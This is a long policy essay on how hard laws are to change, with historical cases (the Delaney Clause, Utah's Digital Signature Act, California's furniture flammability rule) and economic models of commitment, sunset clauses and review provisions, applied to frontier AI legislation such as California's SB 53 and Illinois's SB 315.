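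Congress exempted pesticides in 1996, 38 years after it passed the clause. Legislators did not want to vote for allowing carcinogens in food, and environmental groups did not want to give up a strict rule for a vague one. Sunk costs and firms that profited from the rule explain little of the delay, because much of the industry wanted the clause gone. The deadlock broke after another appeals court ruled in *Les v. Reilly* (1992) that the Environmental Protection Agency could not ignore negligible pesticide risks either. The agency then faced having to ban many pesticide uses, and, as with the EU's Digital Omnibus, the prospect of a much stricter rule gave everyone a reason to negotiate. The new law required "a reasonable certainty" of no harm from pesticide residues and added protection for children, and the House passed it 417 to 0.

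The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA cited the clause when it revoked approval of the dye Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a process the agency said does not occur in humans.

### Utah's Digital Signature Act

Utah passed the first digital signature law in the United States in 1995. It gave special legal standing to electronic signatures made with one technology, public-key cryptography, and backed by a certificate from a state-licensed authority. The signer used a secret key to sign a document, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. The certificate confirmed whose key it was.

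The cryptography was sound, but Utah's legislature had also chosen a business model that did not catch on. C. Bradford Biddle had warned of this in *Legislating Market Winners* (*San Diego Law Review*, 1997). Most people bought things online with passwords, credit cards and a click, without getting a personal certificate. In 2000 Congress passed a law that recognized electronic signatures whatever technology produced them, and Utah repealed its act in 2006.

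The act survived for 11 years mostly because nobody had to use the licensed certificates, so the law burdened few people and few had a reason to campaign for repeal. Few businesses depended on it, so legislators could easily repeal it once they considered doing so. Malaysia modeled its Digital Signature Act of 1997 on Utah's and kept it after Utah had repealed the original.

### California's furniture standard

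In 1975, California's Bureau of Home Furnishings issued a flammability standard, Technical Bulletin 117, that required the foam inside furniture to withstand a small open flame for 12 seconds. Manufacturers usually met the requirement by adding flame-retardant chemicals. Most did not want to make separate furniture for California, so the standard spread across the country without any other state having to adopt it. When Stapleton and colleagues tested foam from 102 American couches for a 2012 study in *Environmental Science & Technology*, they found flame retardants in 85 percent of the samples.

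The test did not represent real fires well. Many furniture fires start with a cigarette smoldering on the fabric, and once the fabric is burning, the flames are much larger than the one in the test. Babrauskas and colleagues concluded in *Flame Retardants in Furniture Foam* (2011) that the treated foam gave no significant protection. Researchers had also linked some of the flame retardants to cancer and to impaired development in children.

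The standard lasted because some companies profited from it. State legislator Mark Leno introduced several bills to change it, but they failed. In 2012 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the three largest makers of flame retardants had funded Citizens for Fire Safety, a group that campaigned against such bills while presenting itself as a coalition of fire professionals and other citizens.

The agency could have revised its own standard throughout this time. Governor Jerry Brown told it to do so in June 2012, a month after the newspaper's reports, and the state approved a replacement in November 2013. The new test used a smoldering cigarette to check both the fabric and the foam, and manufacturers could pass it without adding chemicals. A chemical company sued to stop the change and lost. The revision took 17 months, but 37 years had passed before a governor ordered it, so the agency's procedure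 caused little of the delay. In 2020 Congress made the new test the national standard, so the correction eventually spread through copying too.

### A broad statute that aged well

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which Congress passed in 1914, originally prohibited "unfair methods of competition". Congress considered listing the prohibited practices and decided against it. The House conference report explained that "there is no limit to human inventiveness in this field" and that Congress would have to start any list again as soon as it finished.

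In 1931 the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission had to show harm to competitors, which made it hard to act when a company had only misled its customers. Congress fixed this in 1938 by adding a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The commission has since applied that language to television advertising, websites and data security, which Congress did not have to describe in 1938.

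In *FTC v. Wyndham* (2015), a hotel company argued that the 1938 federal ban on unfair business practices did not cover its failure to protect customers' data from hackers. A federal appeals court disagreed, although Congress had never written a data-security rule for hotels. A 1938 rule that named particular locks or filing cabinets would have been useless in that case. The company also complained that it could not have known what level of security the law required, which is a usual drawback of broad wording.

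## When a rule that is hard to change is worth having

The Delaney Clause shows the danger of rigid rules, but people sometimes make a rule hard to change on purpose because they expect that they or their successors will want to break it just when it matters most. This is the commitment problem, in which keeping a promise that was sensible to make can later require a sacrifice.

### Why good judgment is not enough

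In the standard account, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can want what the public wants, understand the economy and always take the best action open to it, and still do worse than a government bound by a rule. This is because people decide what to do today partly by guessing what the government will do later.

One of their examples is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built houses there. Once the houses exist, though, the best policy is to protect them with dams and levees, which are expensive. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government then pays to protect them. If the law had banned building there, the government would have avoided the cost.

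Their main example is inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its natural rate only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose the natural rate is 5 percent, each point of surprise inflation cuts unemployment by half a point, and the government wants to minimize the sum of the squares of the inflation and unemployment rates. If everyone expects no inflation, the government's best choice is 2 percent inflation, which brings unemployment down to 4 percent. But people learn to expect inflation, and the surprise disappears. The economy settles at 2.5 percent inflation, with unemployment back at 5 percent. A government that had to keep prices stable would have had the same unemployment and no inflation.

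Better forecasts or wiser officials would not solve the problem. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymaker already considers all the future effects of each decision. But by the time officials choose, people have already acted on what they expected the choice to be, so officials have no reason to consider how those expectations affected people's earlier decisions.

An AI developer can face the same problem. Suppose it promises to stop training if a model crosses a danger threshold before the safeguards are ready. Two years later this happens, and in the same week a rival releases an equally capable model. If the company stopped now, it would lose customers and do little to prevent the danger, so breaking the promise may well be its best choice at that point.

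The promise was supposed to affect what people did during those two years. Staff who expect their leaders to waive the threshold have less reason to get the safeguards ready in time, just as homeowners build where they expect a dam to protect them. Rivals also have less reason to show restraint if they expect the company to show none. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause before a case like this had arisen, so nobody will learn whether it would have kept the pledge.

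A statute helps because the company cannot waive it and because it can also bind the company's rivals. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models companies that gain from releasing first while the public bears part of the safety risk. In the model, companies release earlier than would be best for society, and one remedy the paper analyzes is a minimum quality standard. A rule that bound only one company would hold that company to its commitments but would not remove the pressure to release first. That pressure also remains if the law cannot reach a serious competitor.

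### A floor with freedom above it

Limiting someone's future choices has a drawback if they will later learn something useful, because they may not be able to act on it. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, studied this trade-off through a person deciding how much to save. The saver has reason to keep some options open, because they will later learn how badly they need money, but also to rule some out, because they know they will be tempted to spend too much.

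When the time comes, the saver chooses spending *c* and savings *k* to maximize θU(*c*) + βW(*k*). U is the satisfaction from spending now, W is the satisfaction from having savings later, and θ is how pressing the need for money is. The number β is below 1 and measures temptation. Beforehand, the saver would have wanted the choice made with β equal to 1.

A saver who faces no temptation should keep every option, while one who will receive no new information should fix the amount in advance. When both temptation and new information are present, Amador and colleagues prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of savings. For many patterns of need, that minimum is the only restriction required.

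This works because a tempted person with need θ behaves like an untempted person with the larger need θ/β. Suppose needs are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8. A saver whose need is 1.3 wants to spend as much as an untempted person whose need is about 1.6. No one's need is really that large, so the saver loses nothing valuable by being unable to spend that much. The best minimum constrains savers even more often than this example suggests. The table applies the paper's formula to these invented needs.

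| β (lower means more temptation) | The minimum binds when need is above | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 27% |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | All |

The paper also applies its results to governments that value public spending more than citizens do, where the equivalent rule is a spending cap. An AI developer's position is closer to this case. The developer need not be weak-willed, but it gets much of the profit from going ahead and bears only part of the harm if something goes wrong. The model suggests that the law should set minimum safeguards, let developers do more, and set the minimum higher where commercial pressure is stronger. SB 53 has no minimum of this kind, because large developers write their own frameworks. The baseline that California's November report recommends would add one.

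Whoever sets the minimum has to know roughly the range of circumstances to expect. Even the developers did not know this in 2023, which is why Anthropic soon dropped some of its first rules.

The result also depends on nobody else being able to check how great the saver's need is. If an outsider could verify this, a contract could specify how much to save in each situation. Similarly, legislators could write more exceptions into a law if they trusted auditors to confirm when one applied.

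### How long a fixed rule can stand

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how bias and change have opposing effects. As in the earlier example, the strictness of a rule runs from 0 to 10.

In a simple model, a flexible decision-maker, such as a company revising its own framework, always knows the best policy but sets it *b* points too low. If the yearly harm from a wrong policy equals the square of the error, this does *b*² of harm a year. A legislature starts with the right rule but leaves it unchanged while the best policy moves randomly up or down, with a variance of *s*² a year. After *t* years the expected squared error is *s*²*t*, so if the legislature corrects the rule every *T* years, the average harm is *s*²*T*/2 a year.

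The fixed rule is better when *s*²*T*/2 is less than *b*², or equivalently, when *T* is less than 2*b*²/*s*². The table gives the longest gap between revisions at which the fixed rule does at least as well.

| Bias | Slow drift (*s* = 1) | Faster drift (*s* = 2) | Fast drift (*s* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* = 1 | 2 years | 6 months | Under 3 months |
| *b* = 2 | 8 years | 2 years | About 11 months |
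| *b* = 3 | 18 years | 4½ years | 2 years |

Doubling the bias makes the acceptable gap four times as long, and doubling the drift cuts it to a quarter. With a bias of 2 and slow drift, even a slow legislature does better than the company. With the same bias and fast drift, it would have to revise the rule more than once a year to do better. California would need 529 days from OpenAI's disclosure to bring a new incident definition into force by the ordinary route, which is fast enough when drift is slow but not when it is fast.

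Nobody has measured *b* or *s* for AI, and *s* differs from one part of a law to another. What counts as a catastrophe changes little from year to year, while the computation needed to build a dangerous model can fall by half in months. Legislators therefore have a stronger case for making the duty to prevent catastrophes hard to change than for doing the same with the computation threshold that determines which models the duty covers.

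The model assumes that the legislature starts at the right policy, which favors the fixed rule. If the legislature instead starts *e* points off and repeats that error at each revision, the limit becomes 2(*b*² − *e*²)/*s*². With a bias of 2, slow drift and an initial error of 1, the limit falls from 8 years to 6. If the initial error is as large as the company's bias, the fixed rule is never better.

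If the best policy instead moves one point a year, always in the same direction, the error builds up faster, and with a bias of 2 the limit falls from 8 years to about 3½. But if legislators know the direction, they can write the expected change into the law from the start, for example as a threshold that falls each year.

The model also leaves out the investments that companies make because they expect a rule to last. A company that must meet the same security standard for ten years can justify building a secure data center, but one that expects the standard to change next year may wait. Kydland and Prescott made the same point about investment tax credits, whose effect depends on what businesses expect the credits to be later. Counting these investments strengthens the case for the fixed rule, though companies that have made them may defend the rule after it no longer serves its purpose.

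Squaring the error treats a rule that is too strict as no better or worse than one that is too lax by the same amount. If a lax rule could allow a catastrophe, *b*² understates the harm from the company's bias, but squaring also understates the harm from any drift that leaves the statute too weak. The bias is also unlikely to stay constant. It is probably greatest just after a rival's release, when the company is deciding whether to keep its most expensive promise, so averaging it over quiet years would understate the value of a fixed rule.

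### The option value of waiting

Legislators also have to decide when to commit to a rule. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), which argues against passing AI bills now, borrows from finance the concept of a real option, the right but not the obligation to make an investment later. A company that can wait should not commit merely because it expects a profit, since committing means giving up the chance to learn more first. Rinehart argues that a regulator has a similar option, so a new rule should be worth more than the flexibility lost by adopting it.

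Suppose there is an even chance that a danger is real. A law passed now cannot be repealed, and it is worth 10 if the danger is real and -6 if it is not, so on average it is worth 2. If legislators wait a year, they will know whether the danger is real and pass the law only if they need it, but a real danger will do some harm in the meantime.

| Situation | Pass now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| A real danger does 2 points of harm during the year | 2 | 4 |
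| The same, but with only an even chance of passing the law later | 2 | 1.5 |
| A real danger does 20 points of irreversible harm during the year | 2 | −5 |

In the first row, waiting is worth twice as much as acting. According to *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of when companies should adopt AI, an option requires a credible right to act later, a limited downside and a real decision still to come. The other two rows don't meet all of these conditions, because gridlock weakens the right to act later and irreversible harm removes the limit on the downside.

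Rinehart replies to such worries that the federal government already has more than 500 regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, along with consumer protection and product recall powers. He thinks federal rather than state law should deal with speculative risks, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". His point about detection supports laws like California's, which are mostly about disclosure and reporting.

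Rinehart also acknowledges that a regulator's freedom to act later looks like legal uncertainty to a company. If waiting makes companies delay investments or lobby for any law that would settle the question, it does more harm than the example accounts for.

### When the harm is irreversible

The argument for waiting to regulate can also favor restrictions, because a society can instead wait to use the technology. Gans (2024) describes work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that finds a precautionary reason to delay adopting AI until people are more confident that it will not cause harm. The choice depends on which mistake is harder to undo. A legislature can repeal a bad law, with difficulty, but nobody can recall model weights once they are public. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) also assumes irreversibility in its model of research: "once we have learnt to build bombs, we will always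 know how to".

Climate economists have worked on this problem for longer. A stylized example in *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) compares cutting emissions now with waiting to learn how sensitive the climate is. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and a tipping point could come soon. For AI, people disagree about both how fast researchers are learning and how fast the technology is changing. Researchers have learned a lot about frontier models in three years, but the models have also changed a lot.

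*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), the most relevant formal work on timing, compares learning by using a technology with learning by letting time pass. It assumes that a company cannot scale a technology back down once it has scaled it up, and that the company is at least as well informed as the regulator but more eager to go ahead, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. Its solution is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology can scale in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives.

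The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it ran the project itself with only its own information. The company can go slower, and the public loses nothing if it does, because the company is the more eager of the two. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however eager it is. Like the minimum savings rule, the cap restricts choices only in the direction of the bias.

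They also prove that, among policies with that guarantee, the speed limit is the only one a regulator would never have reason to abandon. The regulator therefore doesn't need to be bound to it. This seems to weaken the case for rigid rules when the regulator, as in the model, shares the public's interests, can always enforce the limit and can change it whenever it learns something. But a company revising its own framework doesn't share the public's interests, and a legislature can't change a law every time it learns something.

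Lawmakers who impose a temporary pause must also choose between a fixed end date and a fixed standard of safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) studies this choice when nobody knows how productive safety research will be. If the law caps the risk, nobody knows how long developers will have to wait, and if it sets a date, nobody knows how safe their models will be by then. The paper also distinguishes risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with each advance. A pause does not reduce the danger of the next advance unless researchers use the time to make it safer.

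### The dispute over early legislation

*How Not to Embarrass the Future* (Dickinson and Frazier, 2025) makes the strongest recent case for waiting. Dickinson and Frazier think lawmakers are much more likely to err by acting too soon than by acting too late. In their view, an early statute will probably get the details wrong, and companies, compliance staff and other groups will then organize around it and keep it in place. They compare writing durable laws for a particular technology to "pouring wet cement during an earthquake". They would rather leave most problems to the common law and, where legislators must act, have the laws expire or face review.

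They give compute thresholds as an example of the errors they expect. In September 2025, they wrote that many more models than legislators intended had passed the threshold or soon would. That fits the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations better than the states' 10^26, which only a handful of models had passed by July 2026.

The history of California's furniture standard also supports the point that interest groups can keep a bad rule in force. It doesn't support the claim that statutes are especially prone to this problem, because the standard was an agency's rule.

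Frazier had expressed an earlier version of this view in opposing New York's RAISE Act, partly because its terms were vague and the state had too few resources to enforce it. Salib (2025) replied that June in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. Although skeptical of AI regulation in general, he argued that such objections apply to almost any law and that the RAISE Act was far better than the average AI bill. He expected that if it failed, the result would be a worse law or none at all.

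Events since then have mostly supported Salib's forecasts. He doubted that Congress would pass an AI safety law soon, and by December 2026 it had not. He also thought that states might copy one another instead of creating conflicting rules, and New York and Illinois copied much of California's law.

But critics of a bill sometimes get a milder law instead of no law, as they did when New York rewrote the RAISE Act and when California passed SB 53 after the veto of SB 1047. Whether the milder law is worse depends on the provision. SB 53 was easier for companies to accept, but it did not require them to report the July 2026 intrusions, as SB 1047 probably would have.

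Two other LawAI writers accept more of the argument about stickiness. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, agree that governments predict technology badly and that regulatory systems are hard to change once in place. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. They also point to the $100 million training cost in SB 1047, which the Chinese company DeepSeek undercut within months by spending less than $6 million on the final training run for a leading model's base. (That figure leaves out earlier experiments.)

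From this they conclude that governments should avoid detailed regulation for now but start preparing for it immediately. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers takes years, so a government that starts only when the danger is obvious will probably be too late. They therefore support requiring transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection now. These measures produce the information that lawmakers would otherwise wait for, so there is less reason to delay them. The case for acting now is weaker for detailed safety requirements, which cost more and are easier to get wrong.

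Dickinson and Frazier's argument holds only if lawmakers would learn something important by waiting, the harm in the meantime would be bearable, and an early law would be both badly wrong and hard to repair. The first condition is plausible, given how many of the companies' own early rules turned out to be poor guesses. The second is much less certain for catastrophic risks, because a court can order compensation only after the harm, and the damage from a large enough disaster would exceed what any company could pay.

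They also need legislators to be able to pass a better law once they know more, which is hard to reconcile with their view that legislatures are slow and statutes hard to change. The gridlock that would preserve a bad early law could also block a good later one, as in the second row of the table on waiting. AI statutes also haven't been very hard to change so far. Colorado, New York and the EU have all weakened or postponed duties, though only before those duties took effect.

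Salib's argument needs fewer premises. The proposed bill's burden must be tolerable even if the bill turns out to be unnecessary, a better bill must be unlikely to pass soon, and a serious danger must arrive before legislators get another chance to act. The last premise is the hardest to establish. Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* argues that the case for early regulation requires several things to hold at once, including a leap from harmless models to catastrophic ones while policymakers remain indifferent for 6 to 18 months.

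The intrusions of July 2026 do not clearly support either side. They were a warning, with no reported injuries, rather than a sudden catastrophe. California's governor was not indifferent, yet the state still had no new law more than four months later. The case for early legislation holds even if policymakers care about the risk but act slowly.

The difficulty of changing statutes is also a reason to be careful about removing rules. Winter and Bullock note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a broad ban on state AI laws would probably last for years with no federal law to replace it. They propose that Congress wait to see which state laws are burdensome and preempt only those. Dickinson and Frazier similarly say that any federal law should be narrow, backed by evidence and temporary. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause had no end date when the bill was introduced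 in July 2026.

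## Expiry dates, scheduled reviews and delayed starts

Legislators can make a law temporary by adding a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless they renew it. They can also order a review of the law or delay its start, but neither ends the law if the legislature later does nothing.

### How an expiry date changes the bargaining

In 1789, the First Congress put an end date on an import tax. Some members had seen no need for one, because a later Congress could repeal the tax. Elbridge Gerry answered that the president or a single house could block the repeal, as Gersen recounts in *Temporary Legislation* (2007).

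Gerry's point also applies to the governor who wants a strictness of 4 and the two chambers that want 6 and 7. They cannot change a permanent law at 5 because it lies in the gridlock interval. But if the law is about to expire and leave no rule at all, a strictness of 0, the governor would accept anything up to 8, which is as far from 4 as 0 is. Both chambers would accept anything in that range too. They can therefore renew the law at 5 or agree on 4.5 or 6. Had the law been permanent, the chambers would have blocked a move to 4.5, and the governor would have blocked a move to 6.

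In this example, a senator who wants a 1 and can block any bill could stop the others from tightening a permanent law, but he could not weaken it. If the law is about to expire, he compares every proposal with no law, a 0, which is only one point from what he wants, so he accepts nothing stricter than 2. The others have to choose between a weak law and none. A sunset clause therefore makes a law easier to revise, but it gives the most power to whoever is most willing to let the law expire.

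| If nobody acts, the law | Players at 4, 6 and 7 could agree on | With a fourth player at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 5 | No change | No change |
| Expires to 0 | Anything above 0 and up to 8 | Anything above 0 and up to 2 |
| Tightens to 9 | Anything from 5 to just below 9 | Anything from 5 to just below 9 |

Jason Oh reached a similar result in *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015). In his model, Congress's decision to renew a temporary law depends on whether a few key legislators would accept the permanent policy that returns if the law expires.

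Legislators can choose what that policy will be. They could, for example, write a compute threshold that falls tenfold after three years unless they set another number. Companies would then want a new law as much as anyone, as they did before the EU's high-risk deadline. But opponents would fight such a bill harder from the start, and if the legislature deadlocked, a threshold that nobody thought sensible could take effect.

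### What legislatures do when the date arrives

Gersen thinks temporary laws suit newly recognized risks. Public pressure to act is often strongest when legislators know least about a risk, and an expiry date lets them respond without committing to a law for decades. Lobbyists also have more reason to be honest with legislators whose support they will need again in three years.

Legislators may not use what they learn. Congress kept extending a tax credit for hiring certain workers despite extensive evidence that it had little effect on hiring. But it let a tax break for employer-paid legal services expire in 1992, and it made a credit for low-income housing permanent. Gersen concludes that neither automatic renewal nor automatic termination is the norm. Better-known laws have a similarly mixed history.

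| Temporary law | First term | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Federal assault weapons ban (1994) | 10 years | Lapsed in 2004 |
| USA PATRIOT Act surveillance powers (2001) | About 4 years | Congress made most of them permanent in 2006; the last few lapsed in 2020 |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (2002) | 3 years | Congress had renewed it four times by 2019 |
| Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (2024) | 1 year | Legislators narrowed it and extended it to July 2027 |

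Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, rejects the claim that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Evidence from US states gives her some support. Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, and about half the states followed. These laws ended agencies unless legislators renewed them after a review. Enthusiasm soon faded because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little. Gersen cites the judge and scholar Guido Calabresi, who found that states had abolished only trivial regulations, which they would probably have repealed anyway.

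Texas kept its system, which has achieved more. A commission of legislators and members of the public reviews about 130 agencies, usually every 12 years, before each is due to expire. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred roughly 50 more. The reviews have a larger effect on the agencies that survive, because the bill renewing an agency also includes the commission's proposed changes to it. By the commission's count, legislators have adopted about four-fifths of its recommendations since 2001.

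An expiry date can also give leverage to a politician who minds the lapse less than others do. In Texas in 2017, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the state Senate, held back a routine bill to keep five state agencies from expiring, including the board that licenses doctors. He wanted a special session on two unrelated subjects, property taxes and transgender people's use of bathrooms. The governor called the session and put both subjects on the agenda. Legislators renewed the agencies but passed neither of Patrick's measures.

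In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás distinguishes sunset clauses from experimental legislation. An experimental law applies for a limited time and often to only some people or places, so that evaluators can compare them with the rest. She sees both as useful when technology is changing quickly, as long as legislators evaluate the results before the end date. Frontier AI laws make poor experiments in this sense because the same few developers operate in different states. Illinois will require audits and California does not, but evaluators will have no unaudited group to compare with the audited developers.

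### Three extensions and no update

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. Congress set the law to expire after ten years, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) describes what happened when it did. The first lapse began after 30 September 2025 and lasted six weeks, until Congress extended the protections on 12 November. The second began on 31 January 2026 and lasted a few days. Congress then extended the protections to 30 September, and after that to 11 December.

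This law had more support than most. The White House wanted a ten-year renewal, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), as did members of both parties. But Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee responsible, would not allow a long renewal without a ban on federal officials pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quotes him as saying he has had the amendment ready for more than two years. The expiry date gave Paul leverage because he could hold up the renewal. If the law had been permanent, he could not have won the ban by threatening repeal, because he would have needed a majority.

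An end date is supposed to make legislators update a law, and this act needed updating. The Government Accountability Office reported in November that the act predates generative AI, which makes it hard to report threats specific to AI. But the February renewal changed only the end date, as Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026* explains. A House provision would add a definition of AI and extend the act through 2035, but the defense bill containing it stalled in the Senate over Iran and military spending, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In early December, negotiators were discussing another short funding bill, which could include a fourth extension.

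Short extensions are attractive partly because so much expires at once. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) lists government funding, transport programs, parts of the farm bill and several health programs as sharing a deadline of 11 December. Leaders facing such a deadline tend to put everything in one package, which leaves little time to rewrite any single law.

The lapses seem to have done limited harm. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, though uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. Congress also made the February renewal retroactive to the original expiry, according to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a law firm's summary. Companies could not have counted on that during the lapses.

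A lapse in an AI safety law might do more damage than a lapse in the cyber law, because it would free companies from duties instead of taking away a benefit. The closest precedent is a federal program that required about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to guard against terrorism. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it. Paul objected to passing the extension quickly in the Senate, which did not spend the floor time to overcome his objection. The program lapsed, and inspectors lost their authority over the sites. Chemical industry groups had wanted the program renewed, but two years later Congress had still not restored it.

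Legislators can soften a lapse by letting existing orders stay in force. Macon (2026), writing in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* for a site that campaigns against such surveillance, reports that the law allowing US agencies to collect foreigners' communications without a warrant lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the surveillance continued under yearly court certifications. Supporters of the power want to renew it before the new Congress sits, because they expect Democratic majorities to demand a very different version. An expiry date also affects which politicians will renegotiate the law, and legislators cannot know when they first pass it who those politicians will be.

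### AI laws and bills with end dates

None of the three state frontier laws has a general expiry date. Utah's act, which covers a different subject, is the best example so far of an AI sunset clause working as its supporters hope. It required businesses and licensed professionals to tell people when they were dealing with generative AI. The act was due to expire in May 2025, so legislators had to return to it within a year. In 2025 they limited the professionals' duty to higher-risk conversations and extended the act to July 2027. Dickinson and Frazier, who want more laws with expiry dates, predicted that American legislators would rarely write them, because voters reward visible action and revisions can look like backtracking.

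Utah succeeded with a modest law and one party in control of both the legislature and the governor's office. The White House has since helped stop a frontier AI bill there. An opponent with that much influence could let an expiring law lapse by delaying its renewal, without having to repeal it.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy that ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to put them through the program before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days, the department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight based on the test results. Congress has not passed the bill.

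Choosing how many years a law should run before it expires is difficult. Gersen warns that companies may do as little as possible under an expensive rule they expect to lapse. Legislators may then see poor results and drop a rule that would have worked if companies had expected it to last. A long term reduces this problem, since people treat a law with many years left much like a permanent one. Seven years is probably long enough to justify building a testing laboratory. It is far too long for a compute threshold, because if efficiency improves threefold a year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about 2,200 in that time.

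Legislators could make different parts of a law last for different periods. A numerical threshold that becomes outdated quickly could expire after two years, while the duty to test dangerous models stayed permanent. The law would still need to specify what applies if the threshold expires without a replacement, because otherwise nobody would know which models the permanent duty covered.

Supporters of lighter regulation can use end dates too. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act limited preemption to three years, so opponents could have ended it by blocking a renewal, but under the bill as introduced they would have to pass a repeal.

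### Article 112 and the limits of review

Article 112 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to carry out a set of reviews and report to Parliament and the Council.

| Subject | Due |
|---|---|
| Lists of banned practices and high-risk uses | Every year |
| Broader high-risk categories, transparency duties and the system of supervision | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |
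| Powers and resources of the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models | By 2 August 2028 |
| Voluntary codes of conduct for AI systems that are not high-risk | By 2 August 2028, then every three years |
| The whole act, including whether the EU needs a new enforcement agency | By 2 August 2029, then every four years |
| Enforcement during the act's first years | By 2 August 2031 |

If the Commission finds a fault, it must propose an amendment only "if necessary", and it decides whether one is. It can add some high-risk uses itself, but banning a new practice requires the approval of Parliament and the Council. If they disagree, the existing law stays in force.

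A review therefore does not change the gridlock interval. When the law in the worked example has slipped from 5 to 4.2, a report can prove it, but the governor who wants a 4 will still block an amendment to restore it. The report helps only if it changes what he wants or makes his refusal embarrassing. It may matter more in the EU, where only the Commission can propose an amendment, than in an American state, because a published finding makes the problem harder for the Commission to ignore.

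The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a similar review clause that has been in force longer. The Commission published its four-yearly reports in 2020 and 2024, each a little late, and neither came with a proposal to change the law's main duties. The Commission proposed substantial changes in 2025, without waiting for its next scheduled report, as part of a political drive to simplify EU rules. It proposed the AI Act's first amendments in the same drive, almost three years before the first of that act's four-yearly reports was due.

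Dickinson and Frazier say a review clause should name the reviewer, the measures of success and the findings that will trigger revision or repeal. Article 112 names the reviewer and a long list of subjects, but no finding automatically triggers anything, either there or in California's yearly review of its definitions.

A stronger clause could guarantee a vote. Gersen describes a 1979 bill from Senator Edward Kennedy that would have required the president to review groups of agencies in turn and send Congress recommendations. If the committees had not acted within a year, the proposals would have gone to the floor of each house for a vote. Committee chairs could not have blocked the proposals by ignoring them, and the existing rules would have stayed in force if the vote failed, so no one could have ended a law by waiting. Congress never adopted the idea.

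### Illinois's eighteen months

Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, but the law does not require large developers to publish a framework or hire an auditor until 1 January 2028. From January 2027 they must register with the state, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks or how well they follow their frameworks. One National Law Review summary also gives 2028 as the start date for transparency reports, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but another gives that date only for the framework and audits.

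The case for a delayed start is strongest for the audits. Auditors must have shown expertise in frontier model safety and have no financial conflicts, and few organizations meet both conditions today. A company that becomes a large developer after the audits begin gets only 90 days to hire an auditor. Since one company can evidently prepare that quickly, the long delay seems meant to give an auditing industry time to form. Dickinson and Frazier argue more generally for what they call sunrise clauses, which delay a law until regulators have the staff and methods to enforce it. But a government that dislikes such a law can stop it from taking effect by keeping the agency unready. Illinois avoided this risk by setting a fixed date.

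The framework duty needs much less preparation. The same companies have had to publish frameworks under California's law since January 2026, so waiting two more years does little to help them prepare.

Delay also means a law can be out of date on the day it starts. In the simple model of a fixed rule and a biased company, a rule that takes effect *D* years after legislators write it and stays in force for *T* years does average harm of *s*²(*D* + *T*/2) a year. It does better than the company's own choices only if *T* is less than 2*b*²/*s*² − 2*D*, so each year of delay shortens that limit by two years. With a bias of 2 and slow drift, an 18-month delay cuts the limit from eight years to five. With faster drift, the limit is only two years even without a delay, and an 18-month delay makes the rule worse than the company's judgment from the day it starts.

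Most of SB 315 should go out of date slowly, because a duty to write a framework and have it audited does not depend on any particular technique. The compute threshold is more likely to go out of date quickly. If efficiency triples every year, a capability that took 10^26 operations at the signing will take about 1.9 × 10^25 when the audits start. If efficiency doubles every 16 months, which is the slower estimate, it will take about 4.6 × 10^25.

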